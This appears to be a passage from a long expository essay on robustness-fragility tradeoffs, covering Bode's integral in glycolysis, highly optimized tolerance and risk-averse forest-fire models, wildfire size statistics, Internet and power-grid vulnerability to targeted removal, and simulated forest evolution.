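Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, applied the argument to glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose to make ATP, which powers much of a cell's work. The pathway uses two molecules of ATP in its early steps and makes four later. In yeast, the concentrations of molecules in the pathway sometimes oscillate. Biologists had studied these oscillations since the 1960s without establishing what function, if any, they serve.

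The model tracks the level of ATP and a pool of intermediate molecules. One enzyme consumes ATP to make the intermediates, and another uses them to produce more ATP than the first consumed. The constant *k* measures how fast the second reaction runs, which depends on how much of its enzyme the cell makes and how efficient that enzyme is. ATP inhibits the first enzyme with strength *h*, so the pathway speeds up when ATP runs low. But the first reaction also needs ATP, so a shortage slows it with strength *a*, leaving a net feedback of *h* − *a*.

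Suppose the cell's demand for ATP rises by 10%. The flow through the pathway must also rise by 10%. A 1% fall in ATP speeds up the first enzyme by (*h* − *a*)%, so ATP settles about 10/(*h* − *a*)% below its old level. Stronger feedback therefore holds ATP steadier. But the first enzyme spends ATP before the second returns it, so the response to a shortage initially makes the shortage worse. If the feedback is too strong, the pathway overshoots and oscillates. It is stable only if

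0 < *h* − *a* < (*k* + *g*(1 + *q*))/*q*,

where *q* is the amount of ATP spent for each unit of net gain (1 in glycolysis) and *g* is the strength with which ATP inhibits the second enzyme. With *k* = 3 and *g* = 0, the net feedback must stay below 3, so a 10% rise in demand must lower ATP by more than 3.3%. At the limit, the pathway oscillates indefinitely. In this model the oscillations have no function, and are a side effect of feedback that holds ATP steady.

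Chandra and colleagues prove that no linear controller acting on the first enzyme, however elaborate, can bring the peak of |*S*| below (*z* + *p*)/(*z* − *p*), where *z* = *k*/*q* and *p* is the rate at which errors grow without control. With the values above and *a* = 1, the peak is at least 1.55. They also derive a stricter version of Bode's integral that gives little weight to frequencies above *z*, so the cell, unlike the engineer in the tenfold example, gains little by spreading the amplification over high frequencies.

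The cell can, however, change the pathway. Raising *g* from 0 to 1 lowers the minimum peak from 1.55 to 1.37 and lets the net feedback rise to 5. Raising *k* to 100 instead lowers the minimum peak to 1.02. These changes require the cell to make more enzyme, or a more complicated one, but they don't make it fragile to another disturbance. Fragility is therefore "conserved" for a given pathway, but evolution can trade much of it for a greater metabolic burden.

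Chandra and colleagues looked for the predicted oscillations in living yeast by trying to create the conditions least favorable to stability. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowered the concentrations of enzymes in the intermediate steps, starved them briefly and then gave them glucose without oxygen. Some cells fluctuated before settling down, with a period close to the 36 seconds others had measured in dense suspensions. Cells grown in glucose, which should have a higher *k*, did not fluctuate in this way. None of the single cells kept oscillating, and as of 2011 researchers had seen spontaneous sustained oscillations only in cell extracts and dense suspensions.

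These results fit the prediction about which cells should be least stable. They are weaker evidence for the tradeoff, because growing yeast in ethanol changes more than *k*, and the experiment did not vary the strength of the feedback. A direct test would strengthen the inhibition of the first enzyme and check whether ATP became both steadier after a change in demand and more prone to oscillate. Chandra and colleagues suggest mutating the enzymes in a future experiment. They also acknowledge that the model has limited power to predict quantities.

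### The claim beyond the theorem

Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback loops. It does not apply to forests, genomes or networks in general, or to how a neural network responds to changes in its weights. It also assumes that the controller responds only to what has already happened. Chandra and colleagues point out that organisms can greatly ease the limit by seeing or hearing a disturbance before it arrives, or by anticipating regular changes such as night and day.

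Csete and Doyle nonetheless think that such tradeoffs probably dominate evolution, as they dominate engineering. They argue that most of the complexity in organisms and advanced machines exists to provide robustness, and that it also creates new fragilities. A Boeing 777 stripped of nearly all of its 150,000 subsystem modules would have about the same lift and cruising speed in a wind tunnel, but it could not cope with real flight. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes, of which biologists had classed fewer than 300 as essential in the laboratory. Csete and Doyle think the rest probably exist largely for regulation that makes the cell robust.

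They describe how one solution can create the next problem. Animals need oxygen but can be poisoned by it, so their bodies regulate it closely. A well-regulated body attracts parasites, which animals resist with an immune system that can also attack the body. Transplants and drugs that suppress immunity can treat the damage, but they leave the patient more open to infection and tumours. Alderson and Doyle give an example from computing, where nearly perfect digital hardware made component failures rare but shifted the main source of failure to software.

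Alderson and Doyle also appeal to limits from other fields. Claude Shannon showed that a noisy channel can carry information reliably only up to a certain rate. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Sadi Carnot found a maximum efficiency for heat engines. Alderson and Doyle consider Bode's integral the clearest case of a limit that ties robustness to fragility. They concede that the existing theories rest on largely unrelated assumptions and are "a poor foundation for an integrated theory of robustness".

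Carnot's and Shannon's limits don't imply that fragility is conserved. An engine below Carnot's maximum efficiency can be made to waste less heat without getting worse at anything else. Designers can make errors as rare as they like on a channel carrying less than Shannon's limit, though this may take longer codes and more delay. Bode's integral is unusual because it constrains every feedback loop that meets its conditions, including badly designed ones.

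A different weakness of the medical and engineering examples is that they lack a common unit for benefit and harm. In Bode's integral, ln|*S*| measures both, so we can check that they balance. Nobody has a comparable way to weigh the benefit of an immune system against the risk of autoimmune disease. The examples show that protective mechanisms often create new ways to fail, but not that the new fragility is as large as the old one. If it were always as large, it would be hard to explain why natural selection kept adding such mechanisms.

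Control theorists generally think that moving fragility can be useful. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* describes feedback that keeps the number of neurons in a tissue steady when the number of stem cells or their growth rate changes. This works only if the strength of the feedback is reliable. The tissue benefits if that strength varies less than the quantities it compensates for, just as an aircraft benefits if its controller amplifies frequencies where gusts are weak.

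Alderson and Doyle also accept that some fragility is "gratuitous", meaning unrelated to any tradeoff and presumably avoidable. This makes their general claim more plausible but harder to test. If someone removes a fragility with little apparent loss, a defender can say that the fragility was gratuitous, or that removing it made something worse that nobody has measured. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* reports that yeast with higher yields of ethanol and cell mass tended to have less robust yields, as a tradeoff would predict, but that faster-growing yeast also tended to have more robust growth. The paper suggests that natural selection had already optimized growth rate across many environments. This counts against a universal tradeoff between performance and robustness, but the fast-growing yeast could still be fragile to something the study did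 not measure.

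## The view that much of the fragility can be avoided at low cost

Bode's integral does not apply to the model forest, so only calculation or simulation can show how much yield is lost by making the forest less fragile, and Newman and colleagues did both. They argue that maximizing yield is a poor aim because it leaves disastrous fires too common, even if the firebreaks have no flaws and the designer knows exactly how likely sparks are at each place. They compare it to gambling, where someone who bets to maximize total return is certain to be ruined eventually but could avoid ruin by accepting a lower return.

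### From spark probability to patch size

In their version of the forest, which has no grid, firebreaks divide a total area of 1 into patches. One spark lands somewhere, and the patch around it burns. The designer loses that patch and the land under the firebreaks.

Small patches limit fires but need more firebreaks. On a plane, a patch of area *s* has a boundary proportional to √*s*, so each unit of forest needs an amount of firebreak proportional to 1/√*s*. In *d* dimensions, the amount is proportional to 1/*s*^(1/*d*). Where sparks have probability density *p*, the designer therefore chooses the *s* that minimizes

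*p* × *s* + *c* × *d*/*s*^(1/*d*),

where *c* is the price of firebreaks, adjusted for the shape of the patches. The first term is the expected fire damage and the second is the cost of the firebreaks. Their sum is lowest when

*s* = (*c*/*p*)^(*d*/(*d*+1)).

On a plane, this makes patches 100 times as large where sparks are 1,000 times as rare, the same relation as in Doyle and Carlson's allocation model. It also predicts that on a line of sites, the number of patches in the best forest grows as the square root of the line's length, a power of 0.5. Simulations gave a power of 0.47 ± 0.03.

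If sparks follow a bell curve on a plane, the chance that one lands where the spark density is below *p* is proportional to *p*. Fires of size *s* or more start in exactly those places, so their frequency is also proportional to *p*, and hence to 1/*s*^(1+1/*d*). This is a power law with a cumulative exponent of −(1 + 1/*d*), which is −2 on a line and −3/2 on a plane. On a plane, fires ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. Many other spark distributions give the same exponent with small corrections, but if the sparks follow a power law, the exponent depends on theirs. Newman and colleagues' simulations, on a line of 10,000 sites and a grid of 128 by 128, agreed well with the predicted exponents.

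### A disagreement about the exponent

Carlson and Doyle's simulations on a plane had given an exponent of about −1, which makes disastrous fires less rare than an exponent of −3/2 does. Fires 100 times as large are 100 times as rare under −1 and 1,000 times as rare under −3/2. Newman and colleagues could not identify the cause of the difference, though they suggest that the earlier simulations may have produced too few data points. They planted trees by Carlson and Doyle's greedy rule, so the planting method probably doesn't explain it.

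Work by Manning and colleagues may help explain the gap. The continuum model assumes that patch size varies smoothly, which is a good approximation only where firebreaks are close together. Where they are far apart, patch size jumps at each firebreak, and models that include those jumps can give an exponent of −1/*d* instead. In a one-dimensional model that covers both cases, the exponent is −2 for small fires and −1 for large ones. The corresponding values on a plane would be −3/2 and −1/2. Carlson and Doyle's value lies between them, perhaps because their grid mixed the two cases. But Manning and colleagues analyse the mixture only in one dimension, so the gap on the plane remains unexplained. The case for risk aversion does not depend on which exponent is right.

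### Giving large fires extra weight

COLD changes the designer's aim. Instead of the average yield, the designer maximizes the average of a utility function taken from economics,

*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^*α*/*α*,

where *s* is the share of the forest that burns. At *α* = 1, the utility is 1 − *s*. The designer is then risk-neutral, so a fire twice as large counts as exactly twice as bad. Below 1, the designer is risk-averse. At *α* = −1, for example, a fire that burns 90% of the forest counts as 81 times as bad as one that burns 10%, although it is only nine times as large. For any negative *α*, losing the whole forest has a utility of minus infinity.

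The best design still balances fire damage against firebreaks, but the harm from enlarging a fire now grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. On a plane, a patch of size *s* is optimal where the density of sparks is proportional to

(1 − *s*)^(1−*α*)/*s*^(3/2).

At *α* = 1, the numerator equals 1, which gives the HOT result. A risk-neutral designer will make a patch cover 90% of the forest instead of 10% if sparks there are 27 times as rare. At *α* = −5, sparks would have to be about 14 million times as rare, so near-total fires disappear from the optimal design. They don't disappear in the same way when *α* is between 0 and 1, because the penalty for losing everything is finite.

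When the sparks follow a bell-shaped distribution, the same expression gives the frequency of fires of size *s* or more. The table combines those frequencies with the mean yields that Newman and colleagues found on a 128 by 128 grid. The frequencies are relative to HOT, on the assumption that the smallest fires are equally common in all three designs.

| *α* | Mean yield | Fires burning at least 10% | Fires burning at least 50% | Fires burning at least 90% |
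|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (HOT) | 0.904 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.900 | 0.66 | 1/16 | 1/10,000 |
| −5 | 0.888 | 0.53 | 1/64 | 1/1,000,000 |

The calculation shows that HOT's heavy tail depends on risk neutrality. A designer who optimizes against expected hazards produces the tail only if they also accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for a slightly better average. Carlson and Doyle partly anticipated this in their 1999 paper, which lists tolerance to risk among the tradeoffs behind power laws. Manning and colleagues also accept that heavily penalizing large events in the cost function can cut off the tail, but they add that this moves resources away from small events, which become larger or more frequent.

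The utilities still follow a power law. At *α* = −1, outcomes ten times as bad by the designer's own measure are about 100 times as rare. A designer this averse to large fires makes them rarer but still faces a heavy-tailed distribution of harm.

Newman and colleagues expect people to prefer COLD designs because people are often risk-averse. They are less sure about natural selection, which might simply maximize yield, or might favour COLD designs over long periods because such designs survive rare events better.

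### Why the price is low on the grid

Mean yield falls by 0.4 percentage points at *α* = −3 and by 1.6 at *α* = −5. These losses are small partly because dividing a large patch takes little land. On the 128 by 128 grid, a square of 51 by 51 trees covers about 16% of the forest. A cross of firebreaks through it takes up 0.6% of the land and cuts the largest possible fire there to less than 4% of the forest. A designer who maximizes mean yield would add the cross only if more than about 5% of sparks landed in that square. If 2% do, the cross lowers mean yield by less than 0.4 percentage points.

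Another reason is that tuning added little yield in this example, so giving up some of it loses little. Suppose a designer who knows nothing about where sparks land leaves four rows and four columns empty, which divides the grid into 25 blocks of at most 625 trees. The firebreaks take up 6.2% of the land and one fire burns at most 3.8%, so the yield is at least 0.900 wherever the spark lands. This matches COLD at *α* = −3 and is at most 0.4 percentage points below HOT. If sparks were concentrated in a small area, tuning would add more yield, and moving away from the tuned design could lose more.

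Manning and colleagues noted that the model also understates the expense of firebreaks on a large grid, since real ones are costly to cut and maintain. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that risk aversion could reduce average performance more in other models, including a continuum forest with expensive firebreaks and Doyle and Carlson's allocation model.

In the earlier example with a common hazard (A) and a rare one (B), suppose the designer minimizes the average of the squared loss, a simple form of risk aversion. Hazard B then gets 17.8% of the resource instead of 9.1%, and its damage falls from 10.95 to 5.63. Hazard A's damage rises from 1.10 to 1.22, and the average loss rises by 5%, from 1.20 to 1.26. An even split would reduce B's damage further, to 2.00, but would raise the average loss to 2.00, which is 67% above the minimum. Reducing the largest loss therefore raises the average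 only slightly at first, but much more as the split approaches even. Protecting against B does increase the damage from A, as someone who believes in conserved fragility would expect, but by much less than it reduces the damage from B.

### Flaws and changed hazards

All of these comparisons assume that sparks land where the designer expected and that every firebreak holds. HOT's main claim about fragility is about what happens when those assumptions fail. Newman and colleagues conjecture that COLD also helps in that case. Its largest patches are much smaller, so a gap in a firebreak should join smaller patches, and sparks in unexpected places should start smaller fires. Newman and colleagues did not test this conjecture, and they note that Carlson and Doyle had made a similar one.

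The two-hazard example supports the conjecture for changes that make the rare hazard, B, more common. If the hazards swap probabilities, the risk-averse design loses 5.58 on average, compared with 10.85 for the tuned one. An attacker who always chooses B also does about half as much damage to the risk-averse design as to the tuned one. But the risk-averse design does slightly worse if the common hazard becomes even more dominant. If B stops occurring altogether, it loses 1.22 each time, compared with 1.10 for the tuned design.

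The forest of 25 equal blocks is a useful extreme case for studying flaws, because a designer who cared only about the largest fire would choose equal blocks. One stray tree in a firebreak can join at most two blocks, so the worst possible yield falls from 0.900 to 0.862. Doubling the width of every firebreak would prevent this, but it would reduce the worst possible yield to 0.844 even without a flaw, so on this grid it is better to accept the risk of a single stray tree. But if trees grow on one firebreak site in 37, about half of the pairs of neighboring blocks are joined, and a fire can often spread through much of the forest.

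A later simulation tested how forests fare when the hazard changes, though it did not include risk-averse designs. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* divides a 128 by 128 grid equally among between 1 and 16,384 players, each of whom plants trees to maximize the yield of their own plot, minus any planting cost. A single player is equivalent to a HOT designer. Once the players have settled on a forest, the simulation moves the centre of the lightning to random places and measures how much the forest loses.

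Forests divided among 16 to 1,024 players were much less fragile to this change than the single designer's forest. Those with fewer than 256 players also performed nearly as well as the single designer's under the original lightning in a wide range of settings. Players protected their own plots from fires that started on neighboring plots, which spread firebreaks across the whole forest instead of concentrating them where lightning was most likely. This benefit disappeared when plots became too small. With 4,096 players, each had only four sites, too few for a firebreak to be worthwhile unless lightning was very likely, and almost the whole forest burned when planting was free.

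These results support the view that a design can become less fragile to changed hazards with little loss of performance. They do not support the mechanism that Newman and colleagues proposed, because large fires became more common as the number of players grew, even though the forest became less sensitive to where lightning struck. Robustness to changed hazards and a thin tail of losses under the expected hazards are therefore different properties, and a designer who wants both has to check them separately.

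### Backing off, and hazards nobody listed

Before COLD, Carlson and Doyle proposed in their first paper on HOT that designers "simply back off from the peak yield". In their example of a checkerboard, a stray tree connects at most four single trees, so a fire there burns at most five trees instead of one.

Backing off and COLD use the sacrificed yield differently. Carlson and Doyle's lower-density forest had smaller fires than the one at peak yield, but fire sizes still followed a power law. COLD cuts off the power law by dividing the largest patches, while the checkerboard adds slack where sparks are common. Both sides agree that a designer can gain robustness by giving up yield. Carlson and Doyle say only that this comes "at some cost", while Newman and colleagues estimate how much yield is lost for one kind of protection.

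Neither remedy fully protects against a hazard that the designer has left out. A COLD designer uses the same spark probabilities as a HOT designer, so a region that the designer wrongly believes sparks never reach still gets no firebreaks. Equal blocks avoid that mistake, but they don't protect against other hazards the designer has left out, such as embers that blow across firebreaks. *Robust design from systems physics* makes the same point about industrial design, where an optimal solution is only as good as the model that produced it.

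Some safeguards limit damage without anyone having to predict its cause. Cloudflare's gradual releases limit how many machines receive a faulty file before engineers or automatic checks detect it, whatever is wrong with the file. This helps only if the fault arrives in a release and becomes apparent before the release is complete.

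## Evidence from forests, the Internet and other networks

To decide between the three views, we need to know whether a real system is fragile, whether tuning made it fragile, and whether someone could easily have prevented this. HOT's best-known test against real data uses wildfire records, which mainly show how large the fires were.

### Wildfires

Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, compared these records with Doyle and Carlson's allocation model. (Carlson and Doyle both worked on the study.) They assumed that fires spread over compact areas and that the resources needed to stop a fire grow with the length of its edge. The model then predicts that the share of fires of size *l* or more is proportional to

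1/√(*C* + *l*) − 1/√(*C* + *L*),

where *C* and *L* are cutoffs for small and large fires. The theory fixes the exponent at −1/2, so only the cutoffs and the overall scale can be adjusted. Well between the cutoffs, fires 100 times as large are about ten times as rare.

This curve closely matched four very different fire catalogues: 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land, 298 in the Australian Capital Territory, 164 in Alaska, and 120 large fires in the western United States, reconstructed from tree rings going back to 1150. It also matched about 800 fires in Los Padres National Forest in California between 1911 and 1995. The median fire there burned 0.8 km² and the mean was 12 km². The 15 largest fires, about 2% of the total, burned half of the total area.

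These data count against the standard self-organized criticality model of forest fires, whose exponent of about −0.15 would make fires 100 times as large only twice as rare. They support HOT's simple allocation model, but not the continuum form of its model with explicit firebreaks. Newman and colleagues point out that their solution of the firebreak model has an exponent of −3/2, far from the −1/2 measured in real fires.

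Moritz and colleagues show the match by drawing curves through the data, which is weak evidence that a distribution has a particular form. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman developed a stricter test in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). They fit a power law to the largest events, generate many artificial data sets from the fitted curve, and count how often an artificial set matches a power law worse than the real data does. If this happens in less than 10% of cases, they reject the power law. They then check whether other curves fit better.

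They applied the test to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, and rejected seven. One of the seven was a record of 203,785 fires on US federal land between 1986 and 1996, for which the figure was 5%. A power law with a cutoff fitted these fires clearly better than a pure one. Most of the data sets that passed were also compatible with other curves, such as a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve). The evidence for a power law was convincing only for the frequencies of words in a novel.

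This result may be compatible with the formula of Moritz and colleagues, which also has a cutoff. Clauset and colleagues' best pure power law for fires larger than about 26 km² has a cumulative exponent of about −1.2, much steeper than −1/2. But the formula also steepens near its upper cutoff, and its slope on a logarithmic plot is already −1 at a quarter of the maximum size. However, a formula that can bend in this way is also easier to fit to data that some other process produced.

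Even a perfect fit would not show that tuning shaped the forests. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* describes three families of models that produce heavy-tailed distributions, and only one of them involves optimization. Moritz and colleagues' own simulation program, HFire, optimizes nothing. It spreads fires across a map of the Santa Monica Mountains according to terrain, vegetation and weather, with about eight ignitions and four spells of extreme fire weather a year. Over 500 simulated years, it still reproduced the Los Padres curve almost exactly, apart from the two largest fires.

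Moritz and colleagues suggest that the simulation gets its organization from real vegetation, which has had millennia to adapt to fire. Terrain, regrowth and weather may also be enough to produce the curve, whatever the vegetation's history. Running HFire with the same plants rearranged at random would help distinguish between these explanations.

Weather is another problem for the HOT interpretation. In the allocation model, hazards differ only in their probability, so a rare one does more damage only because it gets less protection. In southern California, the largest fires tend to occur during Santa Ana winds, when humidity can fall below 5% and winds can reach 80 km/h. These conditions are rare, but they also make any fire harder to stop, so the large losses don't show that protection went to more common conditions instead.

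The shrubland simulated in HFire was robust to repeated ignitions but fragile to invasion by a flammable foreign grass. When Moritz and colleagues let the grass grow in burned areas, fires spread more easily and created more grassland, until most fires burned nearly the whole landscape. They did not add the grass to a landscape less adapted to fire, so the experiment does not show that adaptation caused the fragility. They acknowledge that their findings do not prove that HOT explains the structure of forests, and that ecologists know of no selection process acting on whole ecosystems.

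### Hubs and the Internet

Networks are easier to test than forests because a researcher with a map can simulate removing parts of them. Albert and colleagues did this with a map of the Internet containing 6,209 nodes, each an autonomous system (a network under one organization's control, such as an Internet provider's). Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. Removing the most-linked nodes broke the network into fragments once about 3% of all nodes were gone. The same attack broke up a sample of 325,729 Web pages at 6.7%.

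*Bitcoin Under Stress* (2026) reports a similar gap between random and targeted removal of the cables that connect the computers running Bitcoin. The network reached its breaking point only after random removal of 72–92% of the cables. An attacker needed to cut 45% when starting with the cables that had the most links, and only 20% when starting with those on the most shortest paths.

These results show a large difference between random and directed perturbations, but they don't show that tuning caused it. Albert and colleagues produced their hubs with a growth rule under which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links. No one selected the network for its tolerance of random failures. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* suggests that such networks are common because systems need to tolerate errors, which would make them closer to HOT systems. But since growth alone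 can produce both tolerance of random failures and weakness to directed attacks, finding both in a real network is not evidence of tuning.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argue that the Internet's physical network has no highly connected hubs at its center. Their main example is Abilene, a backbone that connected American universities and published exact details of its equipment. Its core was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, and each core router had only a few links. Routers with many links were only at the edge of the network, where they collected traffic from users.

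Engineering constraints explain this arrangement. A router can process only a limited amount of traffic per second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so companies combine traffic before sending it over them. A hub with many fast links across the country would exceed the capacity of real routers and cost too much to connect.

Part of this disagreement arises because the studies use different maps. Removing a node from Albert and colleagues' map means shutting down a whole organization's network, which may contain many routers. Abilene's layout therefore doesn't contradict their calculation, but it undermines the conclusion that someone could break up the Internet by disabling a few highly connected machines.

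### The same link counts with different weak points

The number of links each node has doesn't determine which nodes hold a network together. For example, two networks of 101 nodes can each have one hub with four links, 96 nodes with two links and four nodes with one. In one, the "star", the hub joins four chains of 25 nodes. In the other, the "line", three of the hub's links lead to single nodes and the fourth leads to a chain of 97.

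Removing the hub breaks the star into four pieces of 25 nodes, while removing any two-link node leaves at least 76 nodes connected. The line is weakest near its middle, where removing a two-link node leaves two pieces of 50. Removing its hub leaves 97 nodes connected. An attacker who knew only how many links each node had would target the hub in both networks, but in the line this would do far less damage than removing the node near the middle.

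Doyle and colleagues made this comparison with more realistic networks that all had the same link counts, which approximately followed a power law. In one, HOTnet, the core resembled Abilene's and the most connected routers were at the edge. In another, SFnet, they were at the centre. With the same limits on each router's capacity, HOTnet could carry 576 gigabits per second and SFnet only 4.9, because traffic jammed at SFnet's hubs. SFnet was fragile to the loss of those hubs, as Albert and colleagues would predict. HOTnet tolerated the loss of its most important routers much better, and after substantial damage it still carried more traffic than the intact SFnet.

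HOTnet, a design tuned for performance, was also less fragile to attacks on its routers. This is consistent with HOT, which does not imply that tuned systems are worse than random ones under every disturbance. Like the comparison between a tuned forest and a dense random one, this comparison uses a very poor alternative. A better test of whether tuning creates fragility would compare HOTnet with designs that have slightly lower throughput but more spare links.

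HOTnet did show one sign of a HOT system. When Doyle and colleagues repeatedly swapped the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links, HOTnet's performance quickly collapsed, while the same changes barely improved SFnet's. This shows that HOTnet's performance depends on an unusual arrangement of links, although such swaps do not happen by accident in a real network.

Doyle and colleagues locate the Internet's main fragility in its protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. These rules let the network detect a missing component and send traffic around it, so it is robust to parts that "fail off", or stop working. It is much more fragile to parts that "fail on", or keep working but do harm. A hijacked computer can use the same open, adaptable system to spread a virus or flood a website with traffic. The Cloudflare outage was similar, because a system that quickly delivered defences also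 delivered a faulty file.

This account fits HOT better than the hub theory does, because it links the Internet's fragility to the mechanism that makes it robust. The evidence for it is a set of familiar examples, such as worms and spam. Doyle and colleagues did not compare protocols that differ in adaptability, so we can't tell how much harder the Internet would be to hijack if it were somewhat less adaptable.

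### Rewiring a network against attack

If a network can't have its other strengths without being fragile to attack, removing that fragility should make something else noticeably worse. In *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011) looked for changes that would reduce the fragility without doing so. They used maps of the European power grid, with 1,254 generators and 1,811 lines, and of the Internet, with 1,098 service providers' sites and 6,089 links. Their simulated attacker repeatedly removed the node that had the most links at that moment. Removing 10% of the grid's nodes, or 12% of the Internet's, destroyed about 90% of the connected network.

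They measured robustness by the share of the original nodes still in the largest connected group, averaged over an attack that continued until no nodes were left. This measure, *R*, is at most 0.5, the value for a network in which every node is linked to every other. Unlike a measure of the breaking point alone, *R* also reflects damage that occurs before complete collapse.

The algorithm picked two links at random and swapped their ends, so that links *i* to *j* and *k* to *l* became *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*. Every node kept the same number of links. The algorithm accepted a swap only if it raised *R* by enough and did not increase the total length of the links. Changing two links in the European grid raised *R* by 15%. Changing 2% of the links raised it by roughly a quarter to a third in both networks, and changing about 5% raised it by 45% in the grid and 55% in the Internet.

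Rewiring hardly changed how easily electricity or data could flow between pairs of nodes, calculated as if every link had the same capacity. This is good evidence that some of the fragility was avoidable, at least by the measures Schneider and colleagues used. But the rewired networks were still fragile, because *R* was low to begin with. If only a tenth of the grid remained connected after 10% of its nodes were gone, *R* cannot have been more than about 0.18, and a 45% increase would bring it to 0.26 at most. Each network also finally collapsed at almost the same point as before.

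Moving five percent of the European grid's lines, or about 90 lines, could be very expensive even if their total length stays the same. Schneider and colleagues did not check whether the remaining lines could carry the extra power after an attack. Their results are more useful for designing a new network, where choosing a different layout may cost little. On artificial networks, their algorithm produced an "onion" structure, in which highly connected nodes form a core and less connected nodes surround it in rings. Nodes with similar numbers of links can then often reach one another without going through the core. Average path lengths increased slightly.

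The algorithm may protect a network only from the attack it trains against, though Schneider and colleagues report that onion networks also withstood attacks on the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths. A later benchmark, *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (2026), gives reason to test more widely. In small-world networks, which combine local links with a few shortcuts, attacks on the most connected nodes did little more damage than random removal. Two other ways of choosing targets did much more damage, and a test that chose targets only by their number of links would have overestimated the breaking point by a factor of 1.4.

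### Power grids

Clauset and colleagues found that the sizes of 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002 were compatible with a power law. But their fit used only the 59 largest, too few to rule out even an exponential distribution, in which very large blackouts would be much rarer. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers an explanation that requires no tuning. Some cities are vastly larger than others, so a single disconnection affects far more people in some places. In its simulations of the German grid under moderate load, nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one disconnection. Clauset and colleagues' estimates fit this explanation, with nearly the same exponent for blackouts (2.3) as for the populations of American cities (2.37).

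A more direct test for a tradeoff is to make a grid more robust to one disturbance and see whether another becomes more damaging. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes a warning that suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely. One possible reason is that operators strengthen lines that have failed, so a grid with fewer small failures may get fewer upgrades and run closer to its limits.

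*Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to stabilize power grids by having appliances such as heaters and refrigerators postpone their work whenever the grid's frequency moved outside a set range. This reduced small and medium swings in frequency but made large ones more likely, because many postponed tasks could resume at about the same time. The tradeoff came from poor coordination. In a revised scheme, groups of appliances communicated so that their actions offset one another, which almost eliminated the large swings.

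Carreras and colleagues then simulated years of blackouts on an artificial 400-node grid in which failed lines were repaired and strengthened. They added random bursts of demand, which made blackouts more frequent, and let consumers delay those bursts at busy times. When the bursts were small, the delays brought blackouts back to about their original frequency without making the largest ones more likely, though medium-sized ones became somewhat more common. When the bursts were larger, delaying demand still helped but did not fully offset their effect. The researchers did not estimate the cost of the equipment or of the inconvenience to consumers.

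Brandner, Hellmann and colleagues (2026), in *Nodal Braess's paradox and inertia destabilization with dynamic node and line failures*, found a tradeoff between the robustness of a power grid's parts and the robustness of the whole grid. In their model, generating equipment disconnects if its frequency strays too far from normal, and a line disconnects if it carries too much power. They removed one line at a time from a standard 73-node test grid and from 32 artificial 100-node networks, and counted the failures that followed.

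Letting equipment tolerate larger frequency swings often made cascades worse. In the artificial networks, Brandner and colleagues widened the permitted deviation from 0.03 to 0.15 Hz. Among cascades that spread beyond the first line, 52% became larger and 35% smaller, with an average increase of about five failures. Equipment that stays connected keeps feeding surplus power into the grid, which can make nearby power flows overshoot and overload neighbouring lines. These flows settle quickly if the equipment disconnects early. The test grid behaved similarly.

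They found a related problem with inertia, the tendency of generators and similar equipment to resist changes in frequency. More inertia kept frequencies steadier, so less equipment disconnected, but it also made power flows overshoot further and overload more lines. This looks like fragility moving from one part of the system to another. But the problem disappeared when they increased damping, which makes swings die out faster, in proportion to inertia. Speeding up the sensor had a similar effect in Csete and Doyle's feedback loop.

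Nobody optimized these model grids, so the results do not show that tuning causes fragility in the way HOT describes. The model also leaves out voltage changes, which were central to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and its settings do not represent any particular grid. The tradeoff in the model also depended on which part was strengthened. When Brandner and colleagues let lines carry more power before disconnecting, the number of failures fell.

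## Evidence from cells, genomes and simulated evolution

Natural selection tunes organisms to their surroundings, whereas nobody optimized the model power grids. The disturbances that shaped a real organism are hard to identify, but researchers can choose them when they simulate evolution. Zhou and colleagues did this with the model forest, using mutation and competition in place of a designer.

### Forests that evolve

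Each organism in their simulation is a forest on a grid of 16 by 16 sites. The layout of trees and gaps is its genotype, the part it passes on. Its phenotype (the traits that appear when it meets its environment) is a list of the size of each cluster of trees and the chance that a spark hits it. Its fitness is the yield, a single number calculated from that list. Every forest has two offspring per generation, and on average one site in one of them mutates, gaining or losing a tree. Forests with a yield below 0.4 die, and if more than 1,000 remain, only the fittest 1,000 survive.

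Sparks are about 77,000 times as likely in the upper left corner as in the lower right one, and only about one in 450 lands in the lower right quarter of the grid. The simulation calculates fitness differently for two types of forest. A "tortoise" forest's fitness is its average yield over all possible sparks. A "hare" forest's fitness is its yield after a single spark, which strikes the same site in every hare that generation.

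Both types evolved from random layouts into compact cells separated by straight firebreaks, much like the forests that Carlson and Doyle had designed. The positions of the firebreaks varied between runs, but the cell sizes were similar. Tortoises kept a firebreak across the lower right of the grid, while hares lost theirs because in most generations it only took up space that could hold trees.

In ordinary conditions the hares were therefore fitter. The simulation reserved 50 places for each type, and for long periods the hares held nearly all the others. When a spark finally landed in the lower right, it burned so much of each hare that all but the 50 in reserved places died. The tortoises survived and multiplied until the hares recovered and crowded them out again. Without reserved places, one type took over within about ten generations, mostly by luck. If the tortoises took over, they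 lasted indefinitely, but if the hares did, they eventually died out.

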